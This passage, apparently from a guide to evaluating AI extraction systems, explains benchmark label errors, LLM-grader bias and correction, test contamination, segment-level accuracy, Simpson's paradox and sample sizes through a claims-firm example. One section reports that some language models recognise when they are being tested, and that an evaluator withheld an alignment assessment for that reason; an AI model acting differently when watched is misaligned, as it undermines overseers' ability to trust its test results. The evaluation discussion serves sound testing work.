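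As systems improve, faults in the reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that wrong labels or bad questions caused more than half of model errors on most of the benchmarks it examined. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42–48% of the errors made by the five most accurate image-recognition models were on images whose labels had been flagged as wrong.

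Rechecking the 25 typed forms on which the system and the reference answer differ would cost the firm about £20. This can only raise the score, because it never uncovers a mistake that the system and the clerk both made, so the firm should also recheck a random sample of the forms on which they agree. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) did not use such a sample. Its corrections came from questions on which one system had confidently given an answer that differed from the reference. This found bad reference answers efficiently but left the benchmark's overall error rate unknown.

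### Model graders and their biases

Ordinary software can check whether a policy number matches the reference answer, but free text is harder to score. If the firm also had its system summarise each claimant's account of the accident, many different summaries would be acceptable, and someone would have to read them. Many organisations instead use a second language model, called a model grader or "LLM judge".

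A grader usually receives the question, the grading rules, a reference answer and the answer to grade. It returns a mark or a pass/fail verdict, sometimes with reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 29 models and a group of human examiners marked Thai bar-exam essays using these same four items, without seeing any earlier marks, so their marks are directly comparable. The marking scale can also affect the result. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed best with people when marking from 0 to 5.

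Older model graders often preferred whichever of two answers came first. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no such bias in five graders from 2026, but all five favoured longer answers. Emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts. Graders may also prefer text from their own model family, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple comparison can fail to separate this preference from a real difference in quality. Komarla and Szymanski recommend a grader from a different family that reasons at least as thoroughly as the system it grades.

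An organisation can test for these biases with little effort. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes giving the grader pairs of answers that should tie, such as two identical answers, or an answer and a padded version of it. If the grader picks the padded version much more often than the original, it favours length.

Graders also differ in how strict they are. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose marks correlated equally well with human marks disagreed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A grader can therefore rank answers well and still be badly wrong about how many should pass. Averaging repeated marks from one model made them steadier but no more accurate. An upgrade within one model family shifted marks by up to 13% of the scale, so the firm should record the grader's version and regularly regrade a fixed set of answers. In that study, 20 essays were enough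 to detect four of the five shifts.

### Checking the grader in each segment

A grader that works well on one kind of text may fail on another. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini marked answers to German law problems and agreed with human reviewers on pass or fail with a kappa of 0.60. In a stricter test of whether it could replace an expert, it passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by models, which are the kind an organisation needs to grade when it tests an AI system. *Scalable Oversight* (Retolaza Ardanaz, 2026) found a similar problem at the Dutch telecoms company KPN. Automatic measures followed human judgement on 45 internal call summaries but not on 100 public examples.

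Even a grader with the same error rates everywhere distorts segments differently. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader by its *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs that it passes, and its *specificity*, the share of bad outputs that it fails. Suppose these are 99% and 70%. In a segment where 80% of outputs are good, the grader passes

0.99 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 85.2%

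In a segment where 99.5% are good, it passes 98.7%. It makes the weak segment look better and the strong one look worse.

### Correcting model grades with a few human ones

High agreement with human graders does not make a model's raw grades safe to use. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), when a biased grader had a kappa of 0.81, the statistical test found a difference that did not exist about 37% of the time. The test should have limited such errors to 5%.

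*Prediction-powered inference* corrects for such errors. The model grades a large set of outputs, while people and the model both grade a small random sample. The average difference on the small sample shows how generous or strict the model is, and the organisation subtracts it from the model's result on the large set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write this as

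θ = p − (1/m) × Σ(ŷ − y)

Here θ is the corrected pass rate and p is the pass rate from the model's grades on the large set. The small sample contains m outputs. For each one, ŷ is the model's grade and y is the human grade, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose the firm requires 95% of its claim summaries to be acceptable. The model grades 2,000 summaries and passes 96%. On a separate random sample of 200, it passes 190. Clerks reject the same ten summaries as the model and six more, so they pass 184. The model's pass rate on the sample is 3 percentage points higher than the clerks'. Subtracting this difference from 96% gives a corrected pass rate of 93%, which is below the firm's requirement.

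| Grades used | Estimated pass rate | Lower confidence bound (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 by the model | 96% | 95.3% |
| 200 by clerks | 92% | 88.8% |
| Both, with the correction | 93% | 90.9% |

With the model's grades alone, the firm would have accepted the summaries. The correction also gives a more precise result than the clerks' grades alone. Arawjo gives a formula for the gain:

effective sample = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

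N is the total number of outputs, n is the number with human grades, and ρ is the correlation between human and model grades. In this example ρ² is about 0.6, so 200 human grades combined with the model grades give an estimate about as precise as 440 human grades alone would. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and says a model grader with a ρ² below 0.2 is not worth using.

The method requires people to grade a random sample that the team has not used to adjust the grader. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each condition under comparison. For the firm, this means at least 30 in each segment, but that may still be too few when errors are rare. If the grader is wrong on 2% of outputs, a sample of 30 will contain no disagreement 55% of the time, and the formula will then treat the grader as perfect. One safeguard is to add two artificial disagreements, one in each direction.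 The human grades must also be right, because their errors carry over into the correction, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains.

Chen and colleagues tested the approach on about 1,400 cases in which people had chosen between an answer from Claude Opus 4 and one from a rival model. Two models graded the same pairs, and the researchers used only 10% of the human choices for the correction. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits, aiming for intervals that contained the true result 90% of the time. For some combinations of grader and rival, the uncorrected intervals never contained it. A refined version of the correction came close to 90% throughout, but its intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide because each relied on fewer than 50 human choices. Correction removes a grader's bias, but narrow intervals still require many human grades.

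### When a test result stops describing live work

A model may have seen the test before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, given one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, answered it and then wrote out the next problems in order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the benchmark word for word, including the answers. Leakage does not affect every test. *GIM* (2026) compared the public and private halves of its test across 47 model configurations and found almost identical results.

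The firm's claim forms are private, so leaks are more likely to come from its own developers or suppliers. A developer might paste a test form into the system's instructions as an example, or a supplier might train a model on forms that the firm sends it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) identifies at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that a private test set prevents only one. The firm can search the instructions for test forms in minutes, and it can prohibit training on them by contract. If a test set leaks, the firm has to pay for new reference answers.

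Tuning on the test cases does similar damage, even without any copying. The qualification set is there to prevent this. Arawjo counts even informal changes to a grader as tuning if they are made after looking at its disagreements. Keeping a separate set for the final test means paying for reference answers that the developers cannot learn from.

Changed inputs can reduce accuracy far more. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, Bondarenko and Nikitin (2026) describe their entry in a competition to answer questions about PDF documents. Their system scored 90.1% on documents they had held back and 85.3% on the organisers' validation set, but only 13.6% on the final test. The earlier documents were clean digital files, while the final ones were low-resolution scans with a watermark across each page. The best team scored 85% on the same scans. Bondarenko and Nikitin had checked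 for duplicate documents but had not looked at the pages, where they would have seen the change within minutes. The claims firm can compare a few dozen new forms with its test set each month with little effort. If the forms have changed, it needs a new sample and new reference answers.

Finally, some models can tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. The effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Recognition is also hard to measure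 consistently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that prompts that detect it well in one model can do little better than chance in another. Evaluators therefore have no standard amount by which to adjust test scores.

This matters little for reading claim forms, because a real form looks the same in a test as in live work. It matters more for agents tested on invented scenarios, such as briefs written to draw out a prohibited promise. An organisation can reduce the problem by running a new version on live cases alongside the current process, without acting on the new version's output. The organisation then has to pay for running both and for people to grade the results, and it may wait a long time for rare situations that an invented test can produce at once.

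## How a high overall accuracy can hide a weak segment

Once the claims firm trusts its reference answers, it can work out the system's overall accuracy, the volume-weighted average introduced earlier. For n segments,

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where A is overall accuracy, each w is a segment's share of the volume and each a is the accuracy in that segment. For the firm this is 98.15%, but the weak segment is easier to see in a count of errors.

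| Segment | Forms a month | Error rate | Errors a month | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 22% |
| Scanned | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | 24% |
| Handwritten | 500 | 20% | 100 | 54% |
| All forms | 10,000 | 1.85% | 185 | 100% |

Handwritten forms are 5% of the volume but account for 54% of the errors. The system still passes an overall accuracy floor of 98%, because that floor allows 200 errors a month regardless of which forms they are on. Accuracy on handwriting could fall to 77% and the system would still pass.

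The smaller a segment is, the worse the system can perform on it without failing overall. If the system made no errors anywhere else, it would pass as long as the segment's error rate was no higher than

(1 − floor) / segment's share of volume

For handwriting, the highest possible error rate is 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. In a segment with 2% of the volume or less, the system could get every form wrong.

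Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who work at the insurer John Hancock, report a similar pattern for the fields within a form in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tested models on insurance application forms with 36 fields. A small model they had trained for the task read 89.5% of fields correctly. It was right on about 99% of the nine tick boxes and 93% of the 22 text fields, but only 58% of the five free-form fields, which produced more than half of its errors. GPT-4.1, an older general model without that training, scored 76.8% overall. It did about as well on the text fields but read less than half of the tick boxes correctly, which explains nearly all of the gap between the two models. A buyer could not tell from the two overall scores that the models needed checking in different places.

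### When the mix of forms changes

Overall accuracy can change even when the system reads every type of form as well as before. Suppose the firm takes on a group of customers who mostly write by hand. Handwritten forms double to 1,000 a month and typed forms fall to 7,500. Accuracy in each segment stays the same, but overall accuracy becomes

0.75 × 99.5% + 0.15 × 97% + 0.10 × 80% = 97.2%

The system now fails the 98% floor, and a manager who saw only overall accuracy might send engineers to look for a fault that does not exist. A much smaller change, replacing just 77 typed forms a month with handwritten ones, would also have brought overall accuracy below 98%.

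A change in the mix of segments can also hide a decline within each one. *Visualizing Statistical Mix Effects and Simpson's Paradox* (Armstrong and Wattenberg, 2014) gives an example from US wages. The inflation-adjusted median wage rose by 0.9% between 2000 and 2013, yet it fell in all four education groups, by between 1.2% and 7.9%. The number of workers with a degree had grown by a third while the number without a high-school diploma had shrunk, so better-paid workers made up a larger share of the total. Similarly, if the claims firm introduced an online form and most handwriting disappeared, overall accuracy could rise while the system got worse at reading everything.

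The firm can separate the two effects by splitting the change in overall accuracy into two sums over the segments:

change in A = Σ (new share − old share) × old accuracy + Σ new share × (new accuracy − old accuracy)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of the system's own performance. In the example with 1,000 handwritten forms, the second sum is zero. Armstrong and Wattenberg warn against only adjusting for the mix, because the reason it shifted may be what matters. The claims firm would want to know why more people were writing by hand.

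### Better in every segment and worse overall

The mix of forms can even make an improved system look worse than the old one. Suppose the firm tests two versions on 2,000 forms each. It tests the old version on forms in their usual proportions, but includes more scanned and handwritten forms in the new version's test to learn more about them.

| Forms read correctly | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
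| Typed | 1,592 of 1,600 (99.5%) | 996 of 1,000 (99.6%) |
| Scanned | 291 of 300 (97%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| Handwritten | 80 of 100 (80%) | 425 of 500 (85%) |
| All forms | 1,963 of 2,000 (98.15%) | 1,911 of 2,000 (95.55%) |

The new version is better on every type of form but 2.6 percentage points worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. According to *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025), Simpson saw it as a notable statistical effect, not a paradox. Armstrong and Wattenberg cite a well-known case in which the graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The apparent discrimination disappeared when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

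If the firm weights the new version's results by its usual volumes, overall accuracy is 98.63%, higher than before. Testing both versions on the same forms is simpler still. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) explains that a method that helps in every case must also help on average under any single mix. This applies to averages such as accuracy, but with measures that are not simple averages, a model can score better on each sample and still score worse on the test set as a whole.

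Published rankings also depend on the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared 15 open-weight models and found that 29.5% of pairs switched order between science questions and those on art and sports. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examined a large set of user votes in which no Claude model ranked in the overall top 20, although three ranked in the top five for data processing and analysis. Such requests were too rare to affect the overall ranking. A firm that chose its supplier from the overall list could miss the models that do best on its own kind of work.

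### Choosing the segments

The firm began with typed, scanned and handwritten forms because it expected the system to make more errors on some of them. *Typhoon OCR* (2026) supports that expectation for Thai documents, where all four systems in the comparison made more character errors on handwritten forms than on government forms. Other groupings may matter as much.

| Grouping | Example at the claims firm | What identifies it when a form arrives |
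|---|---|---|
| Document type | Handwritten forms | A program that sorts the images |
| Field | The amount claimed | The field's name |
| Language | Forms in Welsh | The version of the form |
| Customer group | Small businesses | The customer's record |
| Value at stake | Claims above £5,000 | The amount, as the system read it |
| Source | Phone photographs | The channel the form came through |

Value belongs on the list even if the system reads large claims as well as small ones, because large claims need a higher floor.

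Sometimes the weak segment appears only when the firm groups forms in two ways at once, such as by format and language. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 scanned forms and 800 of the 8,000 typed forms are in Welsh, and the system makes 30 of its 45 scanning errors on the Welsh scans. It reads typed Welsh as well as typed English. Accuracy is 97% on all scanned forms and 96.4% on scanned and typed Welsh forms combined, but only 80% on scanned Welsh forms. The same breakdown shows 98.9% accuracy on scanned English forms, which is above the firm's floor, so the firm might be able to reduce review on most of its scans.

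*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of why handwriting may need to be divided by field. It reports tests of 17 models on maternity records from South African clinics. The best models reached about 85% accuracy on fields with a fixed list of possible answers. On free text, even the best model had a word error rate of 50%, or roughly one mistake for every two words. The real test set held only 49 documents, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

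The firm can't test every combination of groupings. Three document types, four languages and three value bands make 36 segments, and each needs enough test forms of its own, as the next section explains. It makes sense to start with the groupings that people who handle the forms expect to matter, and to combine two of them only where there is a reason.

Review can depend on a segment only if the program can identify that segment before anyone knows the right answer. This makes value at stake difficult to use, because the program may misread the amount. If it reads £9,000 as £900, the form goes into the small-claims segment and may skip review. The firm could use the sum insured from its own records instead. Rare codes present the same difficulty, because the program has only the code it chose, which may be wrong. A later section discusses this in the case of the US labour statistics bureau.

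Sorting errors can also put part of a weak segment inside a strong one. If the sorting program filed a quarter of the handwritten forms as typed, the typed segment would gain 125 handwritten forms and about 25 errors each month. The enlarged segment would still be 99.2% accurate, so it would pass, and those 25 errors would go out without human review. The firm therefore needs to test the sorting program as well as the system that reads the forms.

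The firm should decide on its segments before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that wanted to stop checking scanned forms could combine them with typed ones under the name "printed forms". The combined segment would pass easily, with 85 errors in 9,500 forms, an accuracy of 99.1%. A team could also try many groupings until one passed by luck. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires researchers to name subgroups before validating language models that stand in for survey respondents.

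### Weak segments that nobody has listed

A firm can only list the segments it thinks of. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, showed that failures on segments missing from such a list can be serious. Hidden stratification means that the data contain unlabelled groups on which a model may perform very differently.

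Their best-known example is a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The model had apparently learned to rely on the drain. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one, the overall figure mostly described patients whose doctors had already found the problem. The model was worse at finding untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

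Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such groups:

- Experts list and label more detailed categories in advance. This takes a lot of work and misses anything the experts don't think of.
- Someone reads through the errors and looks for a pattern, as the radiologist did. This is cheaper, but a rare pattern is easy to overlook.
- A program sorts the cases into clusters of similar ones, and people examine the clusters with many errors. In their tests this largely separated X-rays with drains from those without, but it did not find the known groups in a set of bone X-rays.

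The claims firm could start by having a clerk read the 185 errors from one month. If 30 of them have a rubber stamp across the amount, the pattern is worth following up, but the firm also has to count the stamped forms that the system read correctly. Thirty errors on 60 stamped forms would be a serious problem, while 30 on 3,000 would be better than average.

Automatic search has developed since 2019. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried it on a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They trained the model on 178,684 images. For each of another 22,263 images, they combined the model's prediction with a numerical description of the image from a separate, general-purpose model. A clustering program used this information to divide the images into 15 groups. They then assigned 22,281 test images to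 the groups and measured the model's performance in each.

The model's accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across patient groups defined by recorded characteristics such as age, sex, race or type of X-ray, and from 61% to 92% across the groups that the program found. Some groups with high accuracy had very low sensitivity, meaning that the model detected only a very small share of the enlarged hearts in those groups.

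| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| A0 | 89% | 10% | 95% |
| A11 | 90% | 17% | 97% |
| A14 | 91% | 15% | 98% |
| A5 | 61% | 98% | 2% |

In group A14, the model was 91% accurate even though it missed 85% of the enlarged hearts. The figures imply that only about 8% of the images in this group showed an enlarged heart, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. The claims firm could have the same problem with a rarely ticked box. If 8% of customers declare an earlier claim, a system that always reads the box as empty is 92% accurate on that field. For such fields, the firm needs a separate minimum for the share of ticked boxes that the system finds.

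The clustering method explains part of this pattern. It used the model's predictions, so some groups consist largely of images the model had scored low, and the model inevitably detects few enlarged hearts in those groups. A11 is one of them, while in A5 the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone. AUC does not depend on the score cutoff for a positive prediction, and only A5 had an AUC significantly different from the rest. The low sensitivities are still failures for anyone who uses the model with that cutoff, but they may be due more to the cutoff than to the patients in each group.

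The method can assign a new image to a group without knowing the diagnosis, so a hospital could send every patient in a weak group to a specialist. Bissoto and colleagues suggest doing this even for groups they could not explain from the patients' records.

A search for weak segments can also miss some of them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) points out that the number of groups strongly affects the result, yet researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a deeper problem with clustering images by a model's internal description of them. Training teaches the model to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to its task, such as how a machine took the picture, but those differences may cause its errors.

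### Confirming a group on fresh data

Any search through many groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Suppose the firm divides 2,000 scanned forms into 40 groups of 50, and the system's true accuracy is 97% in every group. About nine times out of ten, at least one group will have a measured accuracy of 92% or lower. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they search a clinical trial for patients who respond unusually well or badly. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this a "winner's curse". Researchers pick the group because its result is extreme, so the result probably exaggerates how different the group is.

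The remedy is to measure the group again on cases that were not used to find it. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) describe a procedure for this in *Measurement Under Selection*. They start with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compare error rates with and without each property on one part of the test data. They then shuffle the yes and no labels to see how large a gap can arise by chance. Properties that stand out are tested again on the other part of the data, where the gap must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

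In one benchmark, the gap for one property fell from 36 points in the first part of the data to only 5 in the second. In a test designed to contain a real weakness, questions that needed three table lookups had a gap of 67 points in the first part and 48 in the second, which confirmed the weakness even though the gap shrank. Standard statistical corrections for testing many groups led to much the same conclusions, so the firm needs the second set of data but not this particular procedure.

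The procedure also needs enough examples. With only 55 to 80 in each part, it confirmed a true 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. If a suspected weak group doesn't show up again in a small sample, that is little evidence that the weakness isn't real.

The firm can act cautiously before it has confirmation. If accuracy on stamped forms looks low, clerks can keep checking them, and a false alarm costs £0.80 a form. But if a search suggests that accuracy on some group of forms is high enough to stop checking them, the firm should first test new forms from that group, because the search may have picked a group that scored well by chance.

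### What a gap between segments means

Even a confirmed gap does not show what is wrong with a model, or that anything is. Suppose customers over 70 send in 60% typed, 15% scanned and 25% handwritten forms. If the system reads each type as accurately for them as for everybody else, its accuracy on their forms is

0.60 × 99.5% + 0.15 × 97% + 0.25 × 80% = 94.25%

This is 3.9 points below the figure for all customers, and the whole difference comes from how often they write by hand.

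Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when groups differ in the kinds of cases they contain, even the best possible model will usually perform better on some groups than on others. They suggest weighting the results for the whole population to match a group's mix of cases, then comparing the weighted accuracy with the group's own. Here the weighted figure would be 94.25%, the same as the accuracy for the over-70s, so form type explains the gap. If accuracy for the over-70s were 92% instead, the further 2.25 points would need another explanation, such as shakier handwriting.

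The firm can use an explanation like this to decide to work on handwriting, but older customers still get more wrong payments. The explanation also does not change the decision about review, because clerks need to check a segment with a 20% error rate whatever the cause.

The way cases enter the test set can also create or hide a gap. If the firm has reference answers only for claims it has already settled, and forms with poor handwriting take longer to settle, the handwritten forms in the test will be neater than those that arrive each day. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing groups is unreliable in this situation, with or without adjusting for the mix of cases, unless the evaluator can say how the cases were selected.

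Another weakness of the adjusted comparison is that a poor model can pass it. The claims system might read handwriting badly because its developers trained it on too little handwriting. Form type would still explain the whole gap between older and younger customers, even though a better system could remove most of that gap. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) shows how much training can matter. A small model trained on such records scored 95.0% and 96.8% on two reading tasks. In an earlier benchmark on the same type of document, six general models without that training scored at most 25.8% on a different measure. The claims firm can check whether its own handwritten forms are hard for anyone to read by having two clerks read them separately and measuring how often they agree. If the clerks agree on nearly all the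 forms, the writing is legible and the system has room to improve.

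## How many test cases a pass requires, overall and in each segment

The claims firm has chosen its segments and wants at least 98% accuracy in a segment before clerks stop checking its forms. It still has to decide how many forms to test and how many errors to allow. If it tests too few forms, a weak segment can pass by luck. A good segment can easily fail if the firm allows too few errors, and clerks will then keep checking forms needlessly.

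### From measured accuracy to the lower confidence bound

Suppose the firm tests 200 scanned forms and passes the segment if at least 98% are correct, which allows four errors. If the system's true accuracy on these forms is 97%, the segment should fail, but it would still pass about 28% of the time because some samples happen to contain few forms that the system misreads. A segment with a true accuracy just below 98% would pass about 63% of the time.

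The firm can limit this risk to 5% by requiring the lower confidence bound, rather than the measured accuracy, to reach 98%. With 200 forms, a pass then requires zero errors, and the scanned forms would pass only about 0.2% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, also gives a pass only when the lower bound reaches the threshold.

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard exact method for calculating the bound in 1934. A tester can apply it without working out the bound itself. The tester assumes that the true accuracy is exactly at the floor and calculates the chance of finding as few errors as the test did, or fewer. If that chance is 5% or less, the segment passes. For n forms, k errors and a floor f, the condition is

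Σ C(n, i) × (1 − f)ⁱ × fⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i forms out of n. A spreadsheet can do the sum. For two errors in 313 forms and a floor of 98%, the formula BINOM.DIST(2, 313, 0.02, TRUE) gives 0.0497, so the segment just passes.

If the test finds no errors, only the first term remains. The chance of n correct readings in a row is fⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

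n = ln(0.05) / ln(f), rounded up

| Floor | Forms needed if none has an error |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.8% | 1,497 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The number of forms needed for testing is roughly 3 divided by the error rate that the floor allows, so a 98% floor requires about 3 / 0.02 = 150 forms. A 99.8% floor, which the firm might set for large claims, requires ten times as many.

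The choice of confidence interval can change the result. Software often prints a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side, and using its lower end would raise the required number of forms from 149 to 183. Some spreadsheets use an approximation that adds and subtracts a margin around the measured accuracy. That margin is zero when there are no errors, so ten correct forms out of ten would appear to prove 100% accuracy.

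The exact method gives a much lower figure for such a small test. After n forms without an error, the lower confidence bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten forms. UiPath's *Gathering validation statistics*, a help page for its document software, tells users to validate at least ten examples of each field so that the platform can compute "meaningful statistics". UiPath offers these statistics as a guide to improving a model. Ten examples may be enough to reveal a serious fault, but they are far too few to justify ending review. The claims system, which is right on only 80% of handwritten forms, would read all ten correctly about 11% of the time.

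The same arithmetic applies to conditions that must never fail. An agent that passes all seven of De Jesus's briefs designed to elicit a prohibited statement could still fail on up to 35% of such briefs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a figure of 2,995 for a rate of one in a thousand. Kaur concludes that for very rare harms no test of affordable size is informative enough, and that other evidence must replace it. The claims firm, for example, could add ordinary software that stops the system from writing to any file except the current claimant's.

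### When a good segment fails

A test of 149 forms with no errors allowed protects the firm well against a false pass, but a good segment can easily fail it. The system reads 99.5% of typed forms correctly, so the chance that it reads 149 in a row without an error is 0.995¹⁴⁹, or 47%. The firm would therefore have a 53% chance of continuing to check 8,000 typed forms a month unnecessarily.

The remedy is to test more forms and allow a few errors. In every row of this table, a system whose true accuracy is below the 98% floor has at most a 5% chance of passing.

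| Errors allowed | Forms to test | Chance that a 99.5% segment passes | Chance that a 97% segment passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 456 | 92% | 0.2% |

Reference answers from two clerks cost at least £1.60 a form, so a test of 313 forms costs about £500 and a test of 149 costs about £240. The larger test is worth the extra £260, because each month of unnecessary checking on typed forms costs the firm £4,800.

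Faulty reference answers make it even harder to complete a test with no errors. If 1.3% of them were wrong, as in the receipts described earlier, even a perfect system would have a 14% chance of matching all 149. The firm therefore needs to decide before the test how it will recheck disagreements, and to apply the same procedure whatever the score.

The number of test cases needed depends heavily on how close the true accuracy is to the required minimum. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a segment passes when its true error rate is below the limit. The tester finds the largest number of errors the rule allows, then calculates the probability of seeing no more than that many at the segment's true error rate. In the paper's example, the limit is a 10% error rate, the true rate is 5%, and 179 cases give an 80% chance of passing. If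 fifty segments must be certified at once, each needs 450 cases. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

The claims firm's true overall accuracy is 98.15%, only 0.15 percentage points above the floor, so the firm would need a random sample of more than 50,000 forms to have an 80% chance of passing a test of overall accuracy. That is over five months of its entire volume.

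### What it costs to test each segment

If the firm draws its test forms at random from all traffic, only about one in twenty will be handwritten. It would need 2,980 forms on average to get 149 handwritten ones, and about 3,400 to be reasonably sure of getting them. The reference answers for 2,980 forms would cost nearly £4,800. If the firm first sorts the forms and then draws 149 from each segment, it needs only 447 forms, and the reference answers cost about £715.

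The firm can often reduce testing further by stopping early. When the plan allows no errors, a segment fails at its first error, which on handwritten forms will come after about five forms on average. Stopping there doesn't increase the risk of a false pass, but it leaves the firm with only a rough idea of how inaccurate the segment is.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, October 2026) uses a simulation to show the risk of relying on an overall test. A regulator certifies an AI system if an audit shows, with one-sided 97.5% confidence, that the system's failure rate is below 5%. An audit of 400 cases therefore allows at most 11 failures. The simulated system fails on 15% of cases in a small subgroup, three times the limit, and on 2% of all other cases.

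| Subgroup's share of cases | Chance that the 400-case audit passes | Total cases for a guarantee on the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.9% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 62.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 33.0% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.2% | 1,560 |

When the subgroup makes up 1% of cases, the audit contains about four cases from it and passes with probability 0.849. A larger audit makes the problem worse, because the system's overall failure rate really is below 5% and a larger sample is more likely to show this. With 1,600 cases, the system is almost certain to pass.

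The last column is 312 divided by the subgroup's share of traffic. An acceptable subgroup needs 312 cases of its own to have an 80% chance of passing, so if it makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample needs 31,200 cases to include that many. An auditor who could identify the subgroup's cases in advance would need only 312.

deVadoss used synthetic data and tested no language model or working system. The probabilities follow from the binomial formula, so they hold for any independent cases with these failure rates. The simulation cannot show how often real systems perform this badly on a subgroup.

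Who chooses the mix of test cases can also affect the result. In another simulation, of 500 invented deployments, a company that described its traffic as easier than it was could raise its average chance of certification from about 2% to 48%. A buyer who accepts a supplier's overall test result risks relying on a score inflated by easy cases, unless the cases come from the buyer's own traffic.

### Testing many segments at once

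Every test has its own 5% risk of a false pass, and these risks add up. Suppose the firm divided its forms into 20 segments and the true accuracy of each was just below 98%, so that none should pass. The chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%

The *Bonferroni correction* limits the combined risk to 5% by dividing it among the tests. With 20 segments, each test may have a risk of only 0.25%, and the error-free number rises to

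ln(0.0025) / ln(0.98) = 296.6, so 297 forms

This is only twice the 149 forms needed for a single segment. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the risk. For the firm's actual three segments, the corrected number is 203 forms.

But the correction makes it harder for good segments to pass. A segment with 99.5% accuracy would have only a 23% chance of processing 297 forms without an error. To raise its chance of passing to 82%, the firm would have to test 753 forms and allow five errors. For all 20 segments, that comes to 15,060 forms and about £24,000, which is a good reason to create only the segments the firm needs.

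The firm can divide the 5% unequally, provided it fixes the shares before testing. It could give typed forms a larger share because they account for most of the possible savings. In simulations by Priye and colleagues, giving more of the allowance to groups that were close to passing increased the proportion of traffic that could go unreviewed by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 11.5 points in the hardest cases.

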